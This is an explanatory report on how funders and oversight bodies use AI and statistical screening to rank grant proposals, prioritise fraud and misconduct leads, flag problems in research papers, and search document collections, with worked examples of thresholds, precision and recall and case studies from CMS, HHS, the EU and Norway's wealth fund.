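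The AI ranking was about as good as the lab's generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals the lab eventually funded, based on more than 200 applications from four past years. A run took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The lab also ran the system alongside its 2025–2026 round and showed the reports to key decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The lab says the reports included points that reviewers had missed about marginal proposals. These are the lab's assessments of its own tool, and its post gives no figures for the level of agreement.

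*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports the least favourable result for AI screening. Six models, all small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, each scored 142 fellowship proposals submitted to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Each model scored every proposal five times, and its average scores were compared with the experts' scores using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean correlation was 0.22 and the best was 0.33. Where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, though only 26 proposals allowed that comparison.

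The models did about as well from the title and summary as from the full text, so the researchers called the scores pattern-based guesses. The test was also hard for the models because they saw no personal information about the applicants, while the experts judged people as well as projects. Larger models might do better, but this study gives no evidence either way.

### Past awards as a flawed yardstick

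These figures are hard to interpret because expert scores are a noisy measure of quality. If two panels correlate at 0.62 and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge of whatever both were trying to measure would correlate with either panel at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.62. A model that reached 0.79 would have nothing left to learn from those scores, but 0.22 is far below that. When individual reviewers disagree more than panels do, the highest achievable correlation with their scores is lower.

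Bias is a worse problem because averaging more reviewers' scores doesn't remove it. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold used the Swedish proposals to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched the 1994 experts perfectly would have reproduced that bias, and a funder that measured only agreement with the experts would have judged the model a success.

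The measure is also partly circular, because a Stanford proposal normally had to get past the generalist reviewers before the lab could fund it. If the AI rates highly a proposal that they dropped, the backtest counts this against the AI, even if the AI was right. The problem can grow in a system that learns from its own output. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect proposals removed by the screen to serve as bottom-class examples in later training, even though no reviewer scored them. A type of proposal that the models wrongly rate poorly could then get lower ratings each year.

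Before the trial, the foundation checked its past evaluations for gender and geographical bias and found no systematic effect. It gives the models no personal information, though writing style could still reveal some, such as an applicant's mother tongue. The published 2025 counts allow a rough check on gender. The screen removed 38 of 316 proposals led by women (12.0%) and 37 of 395 led by men (9.4%). This gap could easily be due to chance, but the foundation should keep watching it.

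Britain is about to produce much more evidence of this kind. In September 2026 UKRI announced a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with people's decisions. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a separate project that will test language models on successful and unsuccessful UKRI applications in four roles, including removing weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer. Such trials can show whether AI would have made the same choices as people, but UKRI would need another measure, such as new reviews by experts who don't know the original result, to find out whether AI's choices would have been better.

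### What a funder has to choose

The main choice is whether to exclude proposals or only rank them. Excluding saves the most reviewing but makes errors permanent. Funders can instead use a ranking to set how many experts read each proposal, for example one for the lowest tenth and three for the rest. This saves two-thirds of the reviews on that tenth, and a good proposal still has one chance of being noticed. But if reviewers run out of time before the bottom of the list, the lowest-ranked proposals are excluded anyway. Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI scores to break ties between proposals that reviewers rate equally, which limits the harm from errors because those proposals have already had a full review.

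If the funder uses the model to exclude proposals, it needs a threshold. Suppose it considers losing a good proposal 20 times as bad as reviewing a weak one. If a proposal has probability *p* of being good, removing it has an expected loss of 20*p*, and passing it on has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The funder should remove it only if 20*p* is less than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/21, or about 5%. If losing a good proposal were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. The calculation works only if the model's probabilities match how often such proposals turn out to be good.

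"Good" here has to mean something like "worth an expert's time", which the "la Caixa" Foundation estimates is true of about 70% of the proposals that reach its reviewers. If it meant "will win a grant", a rule with a threshold of about 5% would let the funder remove an average proposal unread, because only 4.8% of proposals in the 2025 round won.

When several models vote, the number that must agree to flag a proposal also acts as a threshold. In the 2022 shadow test of the three "la Caixa" models, 116 proposals were flagged by all three, 160 by at least two, and 216 by at least one. The foundation chose the most lenient rule.

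The people who reread rejections need a different brief from ordinary reviewers. Their job is to look for a reason to keep a proposal, and the "la Caixa" rule that one doubt is enough suits that job. Ideally, one of the two would come from outside the usual committees, since committee veterans may share the models' preference for familiar projects. The evaluators worried that knowing about the flag would sway them. The foundation answered that hiding it would force them to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose. As a compromise, the foundation could send a random few of the flagged proposals through normal peer review without telling the reviewers. Doing this with 15 proposals a year would need 45 reviews, and the foundation would gradually learn how good the removed proposals are.

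Applicants should know before they apply that AI takes part in the screening, what happens if their application is flagged and whether they can object. Stanford Impact Labs let applicants opt out. Explaining a rejection is harder. The "la Caixa" system can show which sections of a proposal lowered its score, but not what is wrong with them. At MIT Solve, the human checkers thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong in 53% of the applications that both they and the AI failed. They judged 63% of its longer explanations fit to send, and MIT Solve has so far chosen not to send any. The checkers could write two sentences of their own instead.

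The major concern Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had about the system was that applicants could not contest a removal. A short procedure would be enough, because a rejected applicant has less to lose than someone whose existing grant the funder wants to end. If 25 of the 76 applicants removed in 2025 had objected, full review would have taken 75 reviews, three for each applicant. That is about a third of the reviews the screen saved.

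## Choosing which suspicions to investigate

After awarding grants, a funder can't investigate all of them for fraud or other misconduct, so its staff need a way to put the most suspicious ones first. Here, a positive is a grant with serious misconduct, and a false positive is a grant the model flags that has none.

### From records to a queue

The simplest method is a fixed rule. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has rules that flag providers who claim for more than 24 hours of care in a day. *Medicare* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, lists other methods. Some models detect sudden jumps in billing, compare providers with others in the same specialty or area, or map the links between providers who refer patients to each other. Others are scoring models trained on past cases.

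The same methods work on other records. A rule could flag two bids from the same address, and a comparison with peers could flag a grantee who pays far more than others for the same microscope. Software then combines the signals into a score for each grant, firm or author and sorts them into a queue by score. Medicare's models mostly score providers this way, and are rarely used to detect whether an individual claim is fraudulent.

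People examine the leads that the models rank highest. Some welfare-fraud systems failed partly because they lacked this step. Medicare's contractors review each lead before they open an investigation. They also combine the scores with other information. For example, when a tip names a provider, they check whether the models have already flagged that provider. Doctors and billing specialists help design the models, because a strange pattern can have an innocent cause, such as a wave of seasonal illness.

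### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the hypothetical fund, with 100 cases of serious misconduct among its 10,000 grants, uses a model with a recall of 80%. The model flags 80 of the 100 cases. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 grants, or 495.

| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
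| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, a precision of about 14%, so about six flags in seven are wrong. A manager who hears that the model "wrongly flags only 5%" could easily assume that a flag is 95% reliable.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only to 17% even if the model caught all 100 cases. But if the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%, precision would rise to 45%. A fund choosing between models should therefore pay close attention to the false-positive rate, which vendors may not mention.

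More evidence also helps, and its effect is easy to calculate using odds. Before any flag, the odds that a grant involves misconduct are 1 to 99. A flag is 16 times as likely for a grant with misconduct as for an honest one (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99, which is the same 14%. Suppose the fund also gets tips about 10% of the grants with misconduct and 1% of the honest ones. A tip then multiplies the odds by another 10, to 160 to 99, or about 62%. This multiplication is valid only if the tip and the flag are independent. If both arose from the same late progress report, the fund would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

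### When a case is worth opening

The fund can compare expected losses here too, as a funder does when it sets a threshold for removing proposals. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged grant really involves misconduct. Opening a case has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C(wrong investigation), and doing nothing has one of *p* × C(missed case). Opening the case is better when the loss from doing nothing is larger, which rearranges to:

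*p* > C(wrong investigation) / (C(wrong investigation) + C(missed case))

Suppose an investigation takes $6,000 of staff time and costs an honest grantee another $4,000 in work and delayed payments, so a wrong investigation costs $10,000. Suppose also that investigating a real case saves $96,000 on average. Missing a real case then costs $90,000, which is the $96,000 minus the $6,000 of staff time. The threshold for investigating is a 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 10%, chance that the suspicion is correct.

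If the fund left out the grantee's $4,000, the threshold would fall to about 6%, and more honest grantees would face an investigation. The threshold also depends on the size of the grant. If a real case would save only $26,000, the net cost of missing it would be $20,000 and the threshold would rise to 33%.

Institutions sometimes move the threshold without doing any such calculation. Jeneen Iwugo runs the anti-fraud centre at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). In FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*, she says that before 2025 the agency's default was not to act if there was any legal risk. It now weighs that risk against the possible gain. This amounts to a lower threshold, which should stop more fraud but will probably also suspend more payments to honest providers.

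### Fitting the queue to the investigators

Suppose the fund has six investigators, who can each handle 25 cases a year at about 64 hours per case. That is 150 cases, far fewer than the 575 flags. If they picked 150 flags at random, they would find about 21 real cases. They would do better to raise the score that a grant needs for a flag, provided that the model ranks grants well. The results might look like this:

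| Score needed | Real cases flagged | Honest grants flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Medium | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The medium setting produces 149 flags and 50 real cases, more than twice as many as the random choice.

The table also shows why average precision is a poor guide to whether the fund should hire more investigators. On the low setting, 14% of flags are real, which is above the 10% threshold. But moving from medium to low adds 426 flags, of which 30 are real (7%), so most of them aren't worth a full investigation. Moving from high to medium adds 99 flags, of which 20 are real (20%). A fund with only two investigators would have to leave most of those 99 uninvestigated, so it would have a good argument for hiring more.

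A quick check of each flag can save investigators time. Checking all 575 flags for half an hour each would take about 290 hours, and could clear grants where the "mismatch" was only a currency conversion. The fund should also consider the money at stake, since a 15% chance of fraud in a $2 million grant may matter more than a 40% chance in a $20,000 one.

Some fraud happens too fast for staff to read the queue only once a month. CMS's *Crushing Fraud through the Fraud War Room* (2026) describes a medical equipment supplier that submitted more than $24 million in fraudulent claims in one day. CMS suspended payments to the supplier two days later.

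### Learning only from the cases someone investigated

A fund finds out whether a grant involved misconduct only if someone investigates it. This distorts the data from which a model learns.

Suppose half the fund's grants are in the north and half in the south, with 50 cases of misconduct in each. Investigators have checked a random 20% of the northern grants and 4% of the southern ones, and found ten cases in the north and two in the south. If the model's developers label all the remaining grants as honest, the north appears to have five times as much misconduct. The fund then follows the model and sends more investigators north, where they find more cases, and the developers train the next version on even more lopsided data.

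*Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, calls this the "selective labelling problem" and gives Brazil's MARA project as an example. MARA scores civil servants for corruption risk using past convictions, so it learned only from people who were caught. Critics say it reinforces existing patterns. Agencies with strong internal oversight catch more of their own staff, which can make those staff look riskier than people in agencies without it.

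The fund could train its model on only the grants that investigators checked. This works in the example only because they chose the grants at random. They found misconduct in ten of 1,000 northern grants and two of 200 southern ones, or 1% in both. But investigators normally choose grants that already look suspicious, so their results contain little information about kinds of fraud nobody has thought to look for.

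CMS tracks the leads each model in its main fraud detection system produces and the actions that follow, then uses the results to update or retire models. This can identify models that produce bad leads, but not fraud that every model misses. Medicare's contractors told GAO that fraudsters often switch to other services once investigators notice the fraud, and that a scheme may move to another part of the country.

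The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the cases the model did not flag, but when misconduct is rare, it takes many investigations to find one case. On the medium setting, the model leaves 9,851 grants unflagged, and 50 of them, about one in 200, involve misconduct. If the fund used 15 of its 150 investigations each year on grants chosen at random from this group, it would expect to find one case every 13 years.

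Short checks are a better use of the time. Checking 300 random grants for two hours each would take 600 hours, about as long as nine full investigations. To free up that time, the fund would have to leave the nine lowest-ranked flags uninvestigated, and these might include one or two real cases. It could expect to find one or two cases among the 300 grants, if a two-hour check is enough to spot them. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged grants involved misconduct. That could still mean almost 100 missed cases, so the fund would need to combine several years of results to get a more precise estimate.

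The fund could learn faster by checking, say, 10% of the grants just below the cut-off and 1% of the rest. To estimate the total, it would count each case found in the 10% sample ten times and each case found in the 1% sample 100 times. The same weights can correct the model's training data. The fund should tell these grantees that it chose them at random, since nearly all of them will be honest.

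### What Medicare publishes

Medicare probably has the best-documented system of this kind. According to FedScoop, CMS runs about 250 models each day on four to five million claims, more than its 500 or so anti-fraud staff could read. CMS has no authority to deny a claim based on analytics alone, but it can suspend a provider's payments while it investigates, demand medical records before paying, or remove the provider from the programme. GAO found that neither Medicare nor the private insurers it interviewed were using generative AI to identify fraud. Some interviewees worried that such tools would produce made-up results.

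Since March 2025, analysts, investigators, lawyers and law enforcement officials have also met for three hours twice a week to decide the highest-risk cases. CMS credits these meetings with suspending more than $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers, according to *Crushing Fraud*, its annual report for 2025. It later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them (51%).

The 51% figure does not measure the system's precision, because revocation is CMS's own decision and some of the other 122 providers may still have been under investigation. The report doesn't give the number of suspensions that CMS lifted because the provider turned out to be honest. The figures for a later campaign against laboratories have the same gap. *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports 185 payment suspensions from 600 investigations, but a suspension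 is not a finding of fraud.

CMS estimates that its contractors' fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, but GAO did not independently corroborate this figure. Most of it is a projection of what Medicare would have paid if CMS hadn't acted. Only $2.06 billion came from cases in which the agency's main detection system, the Fraud Prevention System, had contributed to the lead, and even in those cases the system's information may have made little difference to the investigation.

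About $7 billion came from removing providers in 2024 in cases with no link to that system. Most of this concerned a single scheme, in which 15 providers allegedly billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS says its suspensions stopped over 99% of the payments. This looks like a success, although many private insurers had independently spotted the same providers.

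Fierce Healthcare's *Trump admin blocks over $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare lab payments* repeats a much larger CMS claim of $42 billion in savings for fiscal 2025. That is about five times the contractors' best year in GAO's figures, so it presumably includes other kinds of savings. An older audit, HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures*, found that CMS could not trace savings to individual models. The auditors also wanted CMS to judge models by the money it expected to recover or keep, not only by the larger amounts investigators first identified.

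Neither GAO nor CMS's annual report gives a false-positive rate. Nobody can calculate recall either, because, according to GAO, there is no reliable estimate of how much fraud there is in Medicare. An outsider therefore can't fill in the four cells of the fund's table for Medicare.

### Newer tools for grants and public budgets

In May 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was using AI to analyse at least five years of audits of states and other grantees. Organisations that spend $1 million or more in federal money a year must submit these audits. The department says that hundreds of its grantees have not done so, and that some serious weaknesses have gone unresolved for five years or more. Grantees that don't fix such problems could lose payments or be debarred.

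AP's *Trump's Health Department is Expanding the Use of AI* reports that the tools include ChatGPT. When asked about safeguards against mistakes, the official in charge, Gustav Chiarello, replied that the department was evaluating public reports and not uncovering new information. This only partly answers the question, because a language model can misread a public report. Many of its errors should still be easy to catch. For example, an official can check within minutes whether an audit is missing. It takes more judgement to decide whether two auditors described the same weakness in different years.

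AP also reports that the administration admitted a major mistake in data it had used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York. AP does not attribute the mistake to AI. HHS says it is too early to estimate savings from the audit programme, and *HHS Expands Use of AI in Detection of Healthcare Fraud* (Mondaq) notes that the department has published no official results. *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the department's inspector general opened an audit in July 2026 of how it governs its AI tools.

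The US housing department, HUD, wants to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment its grantees make to a supplier, and to use AI to analyse the spending. In FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, the department's acting finance chief, Irving Dennis, calls a pilot with ten grantees a "great success". If 1% of grantees had committed serious misconduct, a group of ten would contain no cases about 90% of the time. The pilot may have shown that the software runs, but it was far too small to measure recall.

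Dennis planned to launch the tool on 30 September 2026. A few weeks earlier, it was not in the department's public inventory of AI uses, and the department had not finalised its procedures. The department intends to have people make the final decisions. Dennis gives the example of one grantee paying $1 a foot for lumber and another paying $10, and says both figures may be right. The people deciding will need to know the projects to judge such cases. Housing groups also worry that small grantees can't afford to contest the tool's errors.

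The European Union's common tool, Arachne+, relies on preset rules. It replaced an older version between April and June 2026 and combines data on EU-funded projects with commercial databases on company ownership, sanctions and bad publicity. It then applies 78 risk indicators, down from 107, to score each project, contract or recipient. The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* explains that the tool makes no automatic decisions and that its use is voluntary. From 2028, member states will have to supply data to it, and the Commission will review whether its use should become mandatory.

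There is little evidence on whether ARACHNE works. In a 2024 survey on farm spending, described in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025), 15 national authorities or paying agencies said they used the older version. A third of the agencies using it said it had helped them identify irregularities and fraud, but the report doesn't give the number of alerts they had to follow up. It acknowledges that the many indicators made the tool hard to use and that the weekly wait for results could delay payments.

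An alert can uncover a real problem that isn't fraud. Of the 13,010 irregularities recorded in the EU budget in 2025, only 986 (7.6%) counted as fraudulent, according to Politis' *EU Plans New Strategy to Protect Budget From Fraud*. A funder that measures the precision of its alerts should therefore decide beforehand whether an alert that finds a bookkeeping error counts as correct.

### Flags on research papers

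Research councils face a similar problem with the papers their grants produce. Screening tools compare images to find parts that someone may have copied, rotated or retouched, and compare text with earlier publications. Other checks look for numbers that are impossible or suspiciously regular. *How human expertise works with cutting-edge tools to safeguard scientific integrity* (Evans, 2025) describes how the publisher Elsevier also uses tools to flag unusual changes of authorship and groups of authors who may be trading citations. Elsevier's staff say that people review every alert and that false signals occur, but the article gives no figures.

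A simple arithmetic check can flag an honest paper. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. But if one person skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, which gives a mean of 3.47. The flag would then be the result of a small reporting error, not invented data.

*Pros and Cons of AI Tools in Research Integrity Issue Detection* (2026), a guide by the law firm Choate, lists poor image quality, the limits of older research methods, lost original records and the researcher's intent among the things that AI-based allegations often fail to take into account. For example, biologists once commonly joined strips from different gel images without marking the joins, which many journals would no longer accept. The guide gives no figures for how common such false flags are.

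| Flag | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of an image appears twice | Someone inserted the wrong file, or both experiments used the same control sample | Original image files and laboratory notes |
| Text matches an earlier paper | It is a standard description of a method | Both passages and who wrote them |
| Numbers are impossible or too regular | Rounding, a typing error or missing answers | Raw data and calculations |

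Researchers who publish more images can also expect more false flags. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 0.5% of honest images. A researcher with five papers and eight images in each would expect 0.2 false flags, while the head of a large laboratory with 200 such papers would expect eight. Large laboratories would therefore collect more flags even if their work were as careful as everyone else's, though they may also be more likely to overlook integrity problems, as Savage and McPherson (2026) warn in *Don't Leave it Solely to AI*. An investigator should compare the number of flags with the number of images screened before calling the flags a pattern.

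Before a flag becomes an allegation, an expert in the field should be able to reproduce the problem from the published paper without the tool. An author cannot answer a software score of 0.91, so the expert should then describe the problem precisely enough for the author to respond, for example by stating that two images are identical after rotation although their captions describe different experiments.

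The funder can then ask privately for the original data and an explanation. Under the threshold rule, a neutral question needs much less evidence than a formal case, because it harms an honest author far less. If the explanation is inadequate, the funder still has to establish who produced the image or data. Savage and McPherson note that many claims involve errors by junior researchers that reasonable supervision might have caught, so the senior author named on the grant may not have made them.

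Intent needs separate evidence. US federal rules exclude honest error from research misconduct and require that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Missing originals don't settle whether someone did. Their absence is weak evidence of anything if the paper is 15 years old and the university required researchers to keep data for ten, but much stronger evidence if the author deleted the files after receiving the funder's question.

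## Searching for evidence and verifying what is found

After a flag or a tip raises a suspicion, investigators have to find out whether the evidence supports it. In the hypothetical fund's invoice case, a research institute claimed $60,000 for laboratory equipment, and a former employee wrote that the equipment never arrived. Suppose the fund used its audit rights to copy the institute's file server, which holds 100,000 documents, including 8,000 emails. At a minute per document, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read them all, roughly a working year. An AI search could cut that to a week or two, provided the investigators can tell what it missed and which of its results are wrong.

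### Splitting the allegation into elements

"The institute committed fraud" is too vague to search for. If the fund's rules define fraud as knowingly or recklessly making a false claim to get money, the investigator has to prove all three elements of the allegation: that the institute submitted the claim, that the claim was false, and that whoever submitted it knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. Before searching, the investigator writes down what would support each element and what would count against it.

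| Element | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The institute submitted the invoices as costs | A signed cost claim with the invoices attached | A later letter withdrawing the claim |
| The invoices were false | No bank payment, or a supplier who denies issuing them | A delivery note, a repair record for the equipment, or delivery to a partner laboratory |
| The person who submitted them knew or was reckless | Emails about making up an invoice, or ignored warnings from the accountant | Emails chasing a late delivery, or signs that the supplier deceived the institute |

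Assessing each element separately also keeps strong evidence on one from hiding weak evidence on another. Suppose the investigator thinks the first element is 95% likely, the second 80% likely if the first is true, and the third 60% likely if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. Many tribunals apply their standard of proof to each element and never multiply the probabilities, but the investigator should still know that the whole story is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The weakest element here is the director's knowledge, so searching for more evidence of what the director knew would help more than searching for more delivery notes.

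### Searching in both directions

For each element, the investigator runs one set of searches for supporting evidence and another for evidence against. Both sets cover the same folders and dates, with about the same effort. Separate searches are needed because a search for fake invoices may miss an email in which a technician thanks the supplier for the new centrifuge, since that email mentions neither fakes nor invoices. The World Bank's investigators would have to disclose evidence like this, which helps to clear the supplier.

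Some searches should be neutral, such as one for every document that contains the supplier's name or an invoice number. An ordinary keyword search is usually enough for these. A language model can also suggest innocent explanations that the investigator hasn't thought of, and a bad suggestion wastes only one search. It is safer to run the searches for each side in separate sessions, so that the model's answers in one don't influence its answers in the other.

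Language models can also write the search queries, but their queries may be too narrow. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) tested this on searches for medical studies, using queries that combine terms with AND, OR and NOT. The models' queries generally had higher precision than people's queries, but lower recall. The gap in average recall was about 15%, down from 35% and 60% on the two test collections in an earlier study. Results still depended heavily on the model. With one prompt, GPT-4's queries found about 3% of the relevant studies, while queries from o1, a later model, found about 58%. The manual queries found 72%.

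Those models are now old, and newer ones probably write better queries. But the pattern is easy to overlook in an investigation, because a short list of highly relevant results looks like the product of a good search. The investigator should write some queries without the AI's help and check whether they return relevant documents that the AI's queries missed.

### Keeping a record that others can follow

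The log should record the exact wording of each search, who ran it and when, which folders it covered, how many results came back, and which tool, model version and settings the investigator used. The fund should also save the results, because a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time a respondent challenges the search.

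Searches that found nothing also belong in the log, because the absence of any email about a delivery is evidence against the institute only if the search could have found one. The investigator can test this on equipment known to have arrived. Suppose the search finds 19 of 20 known delivery confirmations (95%), and the institute's staff confirm about 70% of real deliveries by email. The search would then find nothing for about a third of real deliveries (1 − 0.95 × 0.7) and for nearly all deliveries that never happened. An empty result is therefore about three times as likely if the equipment never arrived than if it did, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

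The investigator keeps the documents, quotations and sources that support the case in an evidence file. Every factual claim in the file should link to a passage in a source document, with the document number, the page and the exact words in the original language. Software can then confirm that the quoted words appear there. If a claim has no such passage, the investigator either deletes it or labels it as an inference and lists the passages that support the inference.

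A search can also miss files because the software never read them. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, noticed in February 2025 that searches in its document system were leaving out files because of formatting problems. U4 reports that the office had also been examining how this system and an older one handled punctuation. The office had used the two systems on dozens of cases, and defence lawyers asked prosecutors how the problems might have affected what it disclosed to them.

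The fund can reduce this risk by comparing the number of files it copied with the number the software extracted text from. It puts scans without readable text, locked files and voice messages on a separate list for people to open.

### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose the AI search returns 2,000 of the 100,000 documents. Investigators read all 2,000 and confirm that 1,500 are relevant to at least one element, so precision is 75%. To calculate recall, they also need an estimate of how many relevant documents are among the other 98,000. They read a random sample of 1,500 of these, called a discard sample, and find three relevant documents.

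Three in 1,500 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 98,000 is 196. The search therefore found an estimated 1,500 of 1,696 relevant documents:

recall ≈ 1,500 / (1,500 + 98,000 × 3/1,500) ≈ 88%

The 95% range for this estimate is about 72% to 97%. It is wide because the estimate of missed documents is based on only three relevant documents in the sample, each representing about 65 in the discard pile. The estimate would have been 92% if the sample had contained two and 85% if it had contained four. Finding three would be unsurprising if the pile held anywhere from 40 to 570 relevant documents, and those two totals give the upper and lower ends of the range.

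A larger sample narrows the range only slowly. The table assumes that a larger sample would contain relevant documents at the same rate and that each document takes a minute to read.

| Discard sample | Relevant documents in it | Estimated recall | 95% range | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 100% | 56% to 100% | 5 hours |
| 1,500 | 3 | 88% | 72% to 97% | 25 hours |
| 6,000 | 12 | 88% | 81% to 94% | 100 hours |

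Reading four times as much cuts the width of the range by about half. The extra 75 hours might be justified before a long debarment, but for a $60,000 claim the fund would probably do better to use them for more searching.

The first row can be misleading. Even if the pile holds 196 relevant documents, a sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of containing none, which would make the search look perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. Small samples can also make recall look too high on average. In one of his examples, true recall was 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each pile averaged 31%. His recommended method for calculating the range would give about 74% to 96% in the fund's case, so the choice of method matters much less here than sample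 size.

Vendors sometimes describe a sample by its margin of error. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), "a margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" means little more than that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents. That margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant, not to recall. Two per cent of the fund's discard pile is 1,960 documents, which is more than the total number of relevant documents its search found. The paper also objects to exempting keyword searches and manual review from such checks, because they miss relevant documents too.

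Once the fund has finished searching, it should draw a fresh sample to report, taken from all the files it copied, including those the software couldn't read. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that using one sample both to decide when to stop and to report the result biases the reported range.

Recall counts every relevant document equally, though one delivery note could matter more than a hundred emails about prices. The readers should therefore record whether each document they find in the sample supports or weakens the allegation. If all three help the institute while most of the 1,500 incriminate it, the search was probably one-sided. Three documents are too few to establish that, but they are good reason to search for more like them.

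### Language models in document review

The best evidence on such searches comes from litigation, where each side may have to find and hand over the relevant documents among millions. The law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool, aiR, with an older tool from the same vendor that learns from reviewers' decisions. The test used 45,004 documents from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 relevant. By the expert's judgements, aiR found 87.7% of the relevant documents (95% range 78% to 94%) and the older tool found 64.4% (52% to 75%). Of the documents each tool marked as relevant, 28.6% were relevant for aiR and 39.2% for the older tool.

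Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that this comparison was unfair. The older tool's results included only documents that junior lawyers had also marked relevant, while aiR's results had no such filter. Treating the tools alike removes the advantage:

| Recall, measured against the expert | aiR | Older tool |
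| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool has the last word | 88% | 97% |
| Junior lawyers have the last word | 59.5% | 64% |

Reaching the older tool's 97% took too much manual reading to be practical. But a different classifier, trained on only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, did about as well as aiR. Training took eight seconds on an ordinary computer, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves, so another team should repeat the comparison. The study also covers only one case, about a famous scandal, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

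The difference between the two rows is probably the most important result for an investigating office. The expert considered 73 of the sampled documents relevant, and aiR found 64 of them. The junior lawyers then filtered aiR's results and removed about a third of those 64, leaving about 43.

The expert could be wrong too, and reviewers often disagree. Of the documents that either the expert or the junior lawyers marked relevant, both marked only 32%. Cormack and Grossman cite figures between 16% and 35% for other pairs of professional reviewers. Even when one archivist judged the same documents twice, the two sets he marked relevant overlapped by only 60% to 81% on the same measure.

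This disagreement also affects the discard sample. If a reader wrongly marks one document as relevant, the estimate of missed documents rises by 65. A second person should therefore read every document in the sample that the first reader marked relevant or doubtful. The fund could also write a one-page definition of "relevant" for each element, with examples, before anyone starts reading.

The fund's worked example is also optimistic. aiR's results had a precision of 28.6% and covered about 22% of the collection. The same share of the institute's server would be 22,000 documents instead of 2,000. Relevant documents were also more common in the opioid files, at about 7%, and precision tends to fall when they are rarer. An office that wants to find nearly all the relevant documents should expect to read many irrelevant ones.

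There is little documented use of AI by development banks' investigators. U4 reports that the European Investment Bank's investigations division worked with other international investigators in 2024 to explore how it might use AI, which is not the same as using it on cases. In an OECD survey of 59 audit, anti-corruption and similar bodies in 39 countries, respondents thought language models were most valuable for gathering evidence and reviewing documents, but few had advanced projects. National agencies have gone further. In its Rolls-Royce bribery case, the SFO used software to look for legally privileged material among 30 million documents, and said this cost 80% less than hiring outside lawyers.

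### The Norwegian fund's search for company risks

Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses language models to search public information instead of a fixed set of files. The fund was worth $2.2 trillion and had holdings in about 7,200 companies, according to Fouche's February 2026 report for Reuters. Its team that monitors environmental, social and governance risks began using Anthropic's model Claude in its daily work in November 2024, according to a spokesperson quoted by TradeArabia.

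Since 2025 the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, has used language models to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The models scan public information for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. If they find a possible risk, they search more deeply and summarise the results. Staff receive an AI-written risk assessment within a day of an investment, and they always review the information before making any investment or risk decision.

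The manager says the information behind these flags had often not appeared in international media or in alerts from data vendors. It finds the models particularly useful for small companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may be reported only in a local newspaper. In "multiple instances" it sold its shares before other investors reacted.

This is plausible, because a language model can read local newspapers in almost any language, including some that a vendor may not cover. But a vendor may also have left out a story because it couldn't confirm it. The manager doesn't report how many flags the AI raised or what share turned out to be wrong. It does report that the fund sold or avoided 58 companies in 2025 because of such risks, but that figure covers all its monitoring. The returns are also inconclusive. Risk-based sales of all kinds lowered the fund's equity return by 0.04 percentage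 points in 2025, although they have raised it by 0.68 points in total since 2012.

An investor can also act on weaker evidence than a sanctions body, because selling shares is not a finding of wrongdoing and the manager can change its mind, as it did with 14 companies in 2025. A development bank that received the same flag about a contractor would have grounds for an inquiry, but not for debarment.

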